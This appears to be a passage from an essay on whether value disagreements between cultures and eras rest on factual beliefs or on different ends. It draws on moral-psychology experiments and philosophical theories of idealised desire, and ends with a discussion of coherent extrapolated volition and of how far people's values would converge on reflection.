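In the same year, Elliot Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig argued that many of these differences came from beliefs about the unseen world. Brahmans believed that the son's behaviour could prevent his father's soul from finding peace, and that eating fish would increase the widow's sexual appetite and lead her to offend her dead husband's spirit. An American who believed that a haircut would torment his father might well avoid getting one. On this interpretation, people in both cities thought it wrong to harm others but disagreed about who could be harmed and how.

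This explanation works better for the son than for the widow. Suppose a woman in Chicago became convinced that her husband's spirit was watching and would be hurt if she slept with another man. She might still say that her marriage ended when he died and that he had no right to be offended. Whether she thinks she would wrong him depends on what she believes wives owe their husbands, as well as on whether she believes in spirits.

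The beating is harder still to explain by beliefs about the afterlife. An Indian husband may have thought that his wife was in danger when she went out alone, or that he was responsible for her as a father is for a child. To find out whether he shared an American's ends, an interviewer would have had to ask whether he would still approve of the beating if she had been safe and the family's reputation had not suffered. Shweder and colleagues' interviews did not vary each of these beliefs separately, so their data alone cannot settle the dispute.

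### Acts that offend but do no harm

In a study published in 1993, Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias interviewed 360 people about stories designed to involve no harm. The participants lived in Philadelphia and in the Brazilian cities of Porto Alegre and Recife. Half were adults and half were children, with equal numbers of higher and lower social status. In one story, a woman cuts up her national flag and uses the pieces to clean her bathroom. In another, a family's dog is killed by a car, and the family cooks and eats it without anyone seeing them.

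If people condemn acts only because they expect harm, they should not condemn the harmless acts in these stories. Students at elite universities mostly did not condemn them, and treated them as matters of convention or personal choice. Most other people thought the acts were wrong, especially in Brazil. Among these people, how much a story bothered them predicted their judgment better than whether they thought anyone was harmed. Class often mattered more than country, with educated people in the three cities resembling each other more than they resembled their poorer neighbours.

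But the researchers could not convince everyone that the acts were harmless. In *The Righteous Mind* (2012), Haidt reports that people named a victim in 38% of responses to these stories. Some said the family would get sick from eating the dog. When Haidt left out the responses that named a victim, the differences between groups became larger, so perceived harm doesn't seem to explain them.

This is some of the best evidence that groups can disagree about values while agreeing about consequences. It isn't conclusive, because a woman may say that nobody was harmed and still suspect that people who eat their dogs will become callous. Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman found something similar in 2015 using a later story of Haidt's, in which a brother and sister sleep together once, in secret, with no bad effects. Many people who condemned the siblings didn't believe that this could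 be harmless, so they may have been judging a different story from the one they heard, like the mother in Society A who can't stop picturing a feverish child.

### Who seems vulnerable

The psychologist Kurt Gray thinks people condemn acts they see as harmful, even if researchers call those acts harmless. In 2014 he, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward reported that people were more likely to see victims in supposedly harmless wrongs when they had to answer quickly. This suggests they weren't just inventing victims afterwards to justify their condemnation, since they had little time to do so.

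If Gray is right, people may disagree because they have different ideas about who is easily hurt. Jake Womick, Gray and colleagues examined this in eight studies released in 2024. They measured how vulnerable people thought possible victims were, including the environment, marginalised groups, powerful people such as business leaders and police officers, and religious beings and symbols. Liberals saw marginalised groups as very vulnerable and powerful people as hardly vulnerable, while conservatives saw less difference between groups of people. These assumptions helped predict people's views on abortion, immigration, policing and other issues. In a 2025 review, Gray and Samuel Pratt extend the argument to differences between cultures.

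This is a more general version of Turiel's point about the Brahmans, and it supports the claim about cultures if assumptions about vulnerability are factual beliefs. Some of them are. For example, police officers and liberal students could check how often officers are injured at work. But no one could use injury statistics to check whether God or a flag can be harmed. A person who says that a flag is vulnerable may mean only that people shouldn't mistreat it, and the answer would then express the value that the theory is supposed to explain.

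It is also uncertain whether beliefs about vulnerability shape moral judgments or the reverse. Someone who thinks abortion is wrong for religious reasons may come to see a fetus as more vulnerable, just as a slave owner may believe whatever justifies slavery. An answer given in a few seconds doesn't rule this out, because a person may have held the moral conviction for years. It would be better evidence if changing people's beliefs about vulnerability changed their moral judgments.

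### Correcting beliefs about immigrants

Many Americans greatly overestimate how many immigrants live in the United States, a belief that might be expected to matter in politics. In seven survey experiments over 11 years, Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin (2019) told some non-Hispanic Americans the correct figure and compared them with others who weren't told. People who received the figure gave lower estimates afterwards, but their attitudes to immigration barely changed, even when the researchers told them explicitly that their estimate had been wrong.

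Other corrections have had more effect. Alexis Grigorieff, Christopher Roth and Diego Ubfal (2020) gave Americans several facts about immigrants, including how many there were and how many were unemployed or in prison. People who received these facts became more favourable to legal immigrants. In an experiment published the same year, Ingar Haaland and Roth showed Americans research that found no harm from immigration to local workers' jobs or wages. These people became less worried about such effects, more supportive of immigration and more willing to sign a petition in favour of it.

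Research on inequality shows a similar gap between people's beliefs and the policies they support. In experiments published in 2015, Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues gave thousands of Americans information about inequality and taxes. Many became more concerned about inequality, but most of their views on policy changed only slightly. The estate tax, a tax on what people leave when they die, was an exception. Support for it roughly doubled when participants learned how few estates were large enough to owe it. In 2021 Emanuele Ciani and colleagues at the OECD combined the results of dozens of experimental treatments that gave people information about inequality. On average, the information considerably changed how much inequality people thought there was and how much it worried them, but had little effect on whether they wanted the government to redistribute more.

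Fact-checking can have even less effect on political support. Before the 2017 French presidential election, Oscar Barrera and colleagues showed some voters misleading claims that the candidate Marine Le Pen had made about immigration, along with the correct figures. These voters learned the figures but were no less likely to support her than people who had seen only her claims.

Most of these experiments measured people's answers soon after they read the information. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, and others may have forgotten the facts within weeks.

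### When an attitude doesn't move

It is tempting to conclude that someone who learns the facts and doesn't change his mind must have different ends. But the researchers may have corrected a belief that had little to do with his view. Imagine a voter who judges a plan to admit more immigrants by this formula:

Value of the plan = 10 − 0.2 × (percentage of immigrants) − 20 × (chance that wages fall)

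He believes that 30% of the population are immigrants and that there is a 0.6 chance that the plan will lower wages. The plan is then worth 10 − 6 − 12 = −8 to him, so he opposes it. If he learns that the true percentage is 14, the value rises to 10 − 2.8 − 12 = −4.8, so he dislikes the plan less but still opposes it. If he also learns that the chance of lower wages is only 0.1, the plan is worth 10 − 2.8 − 2 = 5.2, and he supports it, although his ends have not changed.

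If researchers had corrected only his belief about wages, the plan would have been worth 10 − 6 − 2 = 2, and he would have supported it while still believing that 30% of the population were immigrants. So Hopkins and colleagues' result is compatible with Haaland and Roth's. Americans may care much more about how immigrants affect their wages than about how many immigrants there are.

People may also doubt that a policy will achieve what they want. Kuziemko and colleagues found that distrust of the government partly explained why information about inequality had so little effect on people's policy views. A woman can become very worried about poverty and still oppose higher taxes because she expects officials to waste the money. She and a supporter of the taxes disagree about how well officials would spend it, and a graph of incomes won't change either person's mind about that.

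Other people don't really believe the correction, or have never connected the fact with their opinion. A man who repeats the official immigration figure a few minutes after reading it may still think the government is hiding the real number. Someone who has opposed immigration for 30 years, and whose friends all oppose it too, may need more than an afternoon to reconsider.

An attitude that changes is usually more informative than one that doesn't. If people who learn that immigration doesn't lower wages become more favourable to it, and nothing else about the experiment explains the change, then their opposition depended at least partly on a belief about wages. They may also have had other reasons, some of which may concern ends.

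Sometimes what people do depends on what they believe others think. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) surveyed 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. The great majority privately thought women should be allowed to work outside the home, but most of them underestimated how many others agreed. The researchers told some of the men the true figure, then offered all of them either a gift card or the chance to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. Of the men who learned the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the rest. A few months later, the wives of the men who learned the figure were also more likely to have applied for a job outside the home and to have interviewed for one.

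Many of these men did not want their wives at home but thought that other men wanted theirs there. Before the experiment, an observer who saw how few of their wives had jobs might have wrongly concluded that the men themselves wanted this. But about two-thirds of those who learned what other men actually thought still took the gift card. Some of their wives may not have wanted a job, or may have had one already, and some of the men may have worried about what their parents would think rather than their neighbours. Others may have been happy for women in general to work, but not their own wives.

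## Whether full information would bring agreement

Both claims are about what people would value if none of their factual beliefs were mistaken. If the claim about cultures is true, most disagreements about values between, say, Egyptians and Icelanders would then disappear. If the claim about technology is true, a woman in 1900 who knew everything about telephones and the pill would want the same things for their own sake as her great-granddaughter. Nobody can test this directly, because an experimenter can correct only a few of a person's beliefs. Philosophers instead try to work out the results by "idealising" people's desires. They start with what a person actually wants, supply the missing facts, correct any faulty reasoning, and ask which desires would remain.

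The philosopher Peter Railton gave an example in 1986. Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill, craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. If he knew, he would still want to feel better, but he would want himself to drink clear fluids instead of milk.

Richard Brandt, who had studied the Hopi, proposed a more demanding procedure in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). In what he called cognitive psychotherapy, a person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly, and a desire is rational if it survives. For example, a man who fears all dogs because one bit him as a child might lose his fear by reminding himself, whenever he meets a dog, how rarely they bite.

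But learning a fact can also remove a desire without giving the person a reason to drop it. For example, an outgoing man might stop enjoying company after he hears of a death. So if two cultures came to agree after long exposure to the facts, the exposure might have changed their ends rather than revealed ends they already shared.

Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), added that a fully rational person makes her desires fit together. If she wants to help her neighbour, her cousin and a stranded motorist, she may come to want to help anyone in trouble, because this broader desire makes sense of the other three. That desire may then lead her to help people she had never thought about.

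### The same facts and different ends

Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, imagines two men, Paul and Rob, who could each be a struggling artist or a successful banker. Both are fully informed and make no mistakes in reasoning, yet Paul would rather be the artist and Rob the banker. They also care about which preferences they have. Paul wouldn't want to become someone who loved banking, even if that would make him rich and satisfied, because he thinks a life devoted to art is better. Rob is just as attached to his love of competition.

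Suppose Paul and Rob have to bring up an orphaned nephew, and each wants for the boy what he wants for himself. They will disagree about his schooling even though they both have all the facts. Societies B and C likewise agree about the risk of a food but not about whether to eat it.

Correcting people's beliefs therefore makes them agree about every choice only if they already rank outcomes the same way. Anyone who expects Paul and Rob to agree needs a further premise about what would give them the same ends.

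### Whether shared psychology is enough

Harsanyi thought psychology could supply this premise. People want different things because they have different genes, upbringings and circumstances, but he held that the same general laws govern everyone's preferences. If Rob had had Paul's genes and history, he would have loved art too. Harsanyi therefore considered how people would rank packages, each combining a situation with everything that would shape a person's preferences in it. Because the same laws apply to everyone, he thought everyone would rank these packages alike.

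The philosopher John Broome objected in *A Cause of Preference Is Not an Object of Preference* (1993). Growing up among painters may cause someone to love art. We can add "grew up among painters" to the description of a life and ask people to rank that life, but each will still judge it by the tastes their own upbringing gave them.

Voorhoeve illustrates the difficulty by scoring lives from 0, for the one a person would like least, to 1, for the one he would like most. With his present preferences, Paul gives 0.8 to being a struggling artist who loves art and 0.3 to being a successful banker who loves banking. If he came to have a banker's preferences, he would give the banker's life a 1, even though the life he is judging, including the preferences he would have in it, is the same.

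We can write a person's score for a life as

v(situation, causes in that life; causes that shaped the judge)

Harsanyi's conclusion requires the last term to make no difference, but the shared laws don't guarantee this. They imply only that anyone with Paul's genes and history would judge as Paul does.

The last term would make no difference if everyone ranked lives by pleasure alone. Voorhoeve describes two hedonists, one who enjoys music but not food and one who enjoys food but not music. They would choose to spend an evening differently, but they agree about which lives are best because they have the same ultimate end. Assuming that everyone is like them would presuppose what Harsanyi's argument was supposed to show.

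Shared psychological laws could even count against the claim that technology changes only the means. If anyone raised in a certain way would acquire certain ends, an invention that changes how parents raise their children can change people's ends too.

### Whether reason leads to the same ends

Smith thought that reasoning would lead people to agree. When two people argue about whether a third should keep a promise, they seem to be looking for an answer that holds for both of them. Smith concluded that a reason to do something depends on what all fully rational people would want done in the same circumstances. If they wouldn't agree, then on his account there are no such reasons. He admitted that agreement wasn't certain, but he was encouraged that argument had already helped to produce wide agreement on questions such as slavery.

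Derek Parfit made a similar prediction about beliefs in *On What Matters* (2011). He thought there were truths about what matters, and he expected people to have similar beliefs about them if they knew all the relevant non-moral facts, used the same concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and were free of bias.

If Smith or Parfit is right, few disagreements between cultures are fundamental, because few would survive ideal reasoning. But cultures could still have different terminal values today. Suppose a landlord values hierarchy for its own sake, and gives up that value after years of sound moral argument, without learning any new facts about the world. His disagreement with a democrat wasn't fundamental, but it was about terminal values rather than facts or circumstances. Agreement of this kind would support only part of the claim about cultures.

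The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a Caligula who wants only to make other people suffer as much as possible. This Caligula knows all the facts and never contradicts himself. He has only one desire, so making his desires fit together won't improve him.

Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way, except that he doesn't care at all about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this plainly irrational. Sharon Street replied in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that if we imagine such a person in enough detail, and make him perfectly consistent, he seems very odd but not mistaken.

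Smith and Parfit could say that Caligula fails to see that other people's agony gives him a reason to stop. But Caligula would deny that it does, and no further fact about the agony would force him to accept it. We can say that he is reasoning badly only if we count a moral claim among the things a good reasoner must accept.

Caligula's example shows that information and consistency alone don't guarantee agreement, but it doesn't refute the claim about cultures, because no real culture is like him. Human beings have similar bodies, childhoods and fears, so they might agree anyway, but that is a prediction about human psychology and needs evidence. Ordinary people could also disagree more as they become more consistent. Two sisters might both start out wanting to help their neighbour and their cousin, and one might come to want to help anyone in trouble while the other comes to want to help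 only their own people.

### Experiences that don't fit in one mind

Many versions of idealisation require people to know what each possible life would be like from the inside, because someone can know facts about monks, such as their average income, without knowing what it is like to be one. David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued in the mid-1990s that perhaps nobody could know this about every possible life.

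Sobel's example is an Amish woman who doesn't know what other lives her society offers. To know what her life is like, one would have to experience not knowing about the alternatives. Nobody can do that while comparing her life with a Manhattan lawyer's. An adviser might live the two lives in turn, forget each one as it ended, and recover all the memories later. But the adviser would then know what the Amish woman had been missing, so the contentment she remembered might seem quite different from how it felt at the time.

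The order of the lives could matter too. Suppose a man tries life as a soldier and life as a monk. If he fights first, the monastery may come as a relief, and he may prefer it. If he starts in the monastery, the comradeship of the army may make his earlier silence seem empty, and he may prefer soldiering. He could try every order and trust only the preferences that never changed, but this might leave many questions unanswered.

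Rosati pointed out that people's ability to appreciate a life depends on their personality. A shy woman can't find out what a crowded party is like for a bold woman without becoming bolder herself. If gathering all the information would turn her into someone bold, she could reasonably ask why that person's wishes should decide what is good for her.

The woman in 1900 has the same problem. By the time she knew her great-granddaughter's life well enough to want it, she might have become a different sort of person. Her agreement would then be poor evidence that the two women had always wanted the same things.

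### Coherent extrapolated volition

Some writers on artificial intelligence have wanted to put idealisation into practice. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) warn that a very powerful machine built to satisfy people's desires might do so most easily by rewiring their brains so that they wanted only to lie on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend looking instead to theories of what people would ideally prefer.

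Yudkowsky (2004) had already described such a plan in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He proposed that an advanced AI should begin by acting on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured together. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred would ask for box B if he knew this, so a helpful AI would give him box B.

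A harder example involves more than correcting facts. Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people, but in fact he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's extrapolated wishes because a less hateful Fred would be horrified by it. Like Paul, Fred has preferences about what to prefer, and the plan takes these into account.

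People's wishes might still fail to converge, and Yudkowsky describes several ways an AI should deal with this:

- If it can't predict what people would decide, it should leave their options open and wait.
- It should give more weight to strong, clear wishes, so that 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused preference held by 60%.
- It should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about.
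- If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate at all, it shouldn't guess. The attempt should "fail visibly and safely".

He uses cheesecake to illustrate the difference between preventing and promoting. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand. That may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

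Yudkowsky was already revising the plan when he published it. He added that the rules about how much agreement to require might belong in a good future society rather than in the AI's starting design, since they could make the design too hard to change later.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, says that everyone's idealised wishes are unlikely to agree, but the plan doesn't need them to agree about everything. If nearly everyone would want not to be killed by a runaway machine, but people would want different pizza toppings, the AI should stop the machine and not interfere with the toppings. If people agreed about nothing, not even about staying alive, Arbital suggests that the programmers had probably chosen a bad way of working out what people want.

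Agreement can also be unwelcome. Yudkowsky worried that perhaps only 20% of people would turn out to care about kindness, and that the other 80% might agree to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. He refused to write a list of rights into the AI's design to prevent this, because the programmers would then be imposing their own values on everyone else. He allowed that someone might check the predicted outcome first and switch the AI off if it was terrible.

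Bargaining between people with different ends can also be dangerous. Suppose that if negotiations fail, a person chosen at random gets to decide everything. 99% of people would create a heaven, worth 1 to each of them, and 1% would create a hell for everybody else, worth −100 to each victim. For the majority, failed negotiations have an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would do better to give the 1% all the world's resources in return for a promise not to build the hell, and get nothing themselves, which is worth 0. Thomas Cederborg raised this objection to one proposed way of combining people's wishes, and in 2023 Yudkowsky accepted that it was decisive against using a random choice of decider as the starting point for negotiations.

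### Doubts about agreement on reflection

Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who wrote the essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, doubts that people's values would converge on reflection. He calls the idea a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Yudkowsky, for example, thinks the future would lose almost all its value if people spent it repeating one perfect experience, while some of Carlsmith's friends hold values on which such a future would be fine.

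People who agree about nearly everything today may also want very different things in the end. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Both would give money to cure a painful disease. With unlimited power, though, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines near San Francisco that share a track for many stops and then end far apart.

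If the comparison is right, a new technology could reveal that people have different ends by creating situations in which those ends lead to different choices. The ventilator may have done this for doctors who had agreed about every earlier patient. Their disagreement wouldn't show that the ventilator had changed what any of them valued.

Carlsmith thinks a great many people, if given enormous power and time to reflect, would create a future far better than one full of paperclips, so he doesn't conclude that other people's values are worthless to us. Filling the world with paperclips is the standard example of a goal that only a badly designed machine would pursue.

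Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives more detailed reasons for doubt. Nearly everyone values health, but this is weak evidence of shared ends, because health is useful for almost anything a person might want. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both support a new vaccine. As technology makes health and wealth easier to get, people may spend more of their effort on their ends and discover how much those ends differ.

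Some of today's agreement may also come from pressure. In 1890, while the American government was trying to stamp out polygamy, the Mormon Church's president reported a revelation against it, and the Church gave it up. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a walk. If two people start in the same place and each walks ten metres, they will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they could be almost anywhere. If each takes one-metre steps in random directions, they will typically be about 14 metres apart after 100 steps and about 141 metres after 10,000.

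But the result changes if something draws both walkers to the same place. If each moves a tenth of the way towards the same landmark before every step, they will typically be only about 3 metres apart, however long they walk. For Parfit the landmark would be the truth about what matters, and for someone who relies on human nature it might be a need that everyone shares. The comparison with a random walk shows that more reflection won't bring people together without a landmark, but it leaves open whether there is one.

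MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people are more likely to agree if there are moral truths to discover, but point out that people might not act on those truths. Many people believe they ought to give more to charity and still don't. If there are no such truths, people have to choose how to idealise themselves, for example how far to trust their first reactions when these conflict with a simple principle. People who choose differently may reach different ends even if none of them makes a mistake.

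They also consider the reply that advanced AI could settle moral questions by giving everyone better advice. AI could probably correct many factual and logical errors, but people who start with different values might still reach different conclusions after following good advice. Others would ignore the advice. For example, a man may buy his wife a birthday present even though he suspects that, after a thousand years of reflection, he would give the money to strangers instead.

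These arguments are stronger against agreement about the best possible future than against the claim about cultures. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether people would agree closely enough to create a future with most of the value it could have. Creating one might require agreement on exactly which experiences are best. Two people could disagree about that forever and still agree, once they knew the facts, that nobody should bind a girl's feet.

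### Living with different ends

People who never agree may still be able to trade. In Forethought's example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter. If Bob agrees to recycle and Annie agrees to stop littering, both think the world is better for it. In the distant future, people with ordinary tastes might keep our galaxy and leave the others to a minority who want to fill them with as much happiness as possible, giving each group nearly everything it wanted.

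Trade works best when people care about different things. Two people who both think worship is the most important thing in life but worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. So people can share most of their values and still find it hard to compromise.

In a later essay, Carlsmith imagines a group of law-abiding neighbours who mainly want to fill their garages with paperclips. Hardly anyone else would share this end, even with full information. A liberal society could still leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors, because their paperclips take little from anyone else.

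Tolerance and trade help less when one person wants another to suffer as an end in itself, or when someone makes threats. Alice, who doesn't care about animals, could threaten to mistreat many of them unless Bob, who does care, pays her. If he pays, she spends his money on things he doesn't value, and if he refuses, the animals may suffer. Better information could make this worse, because Alice would know exactly how much Bob was willing to pay.
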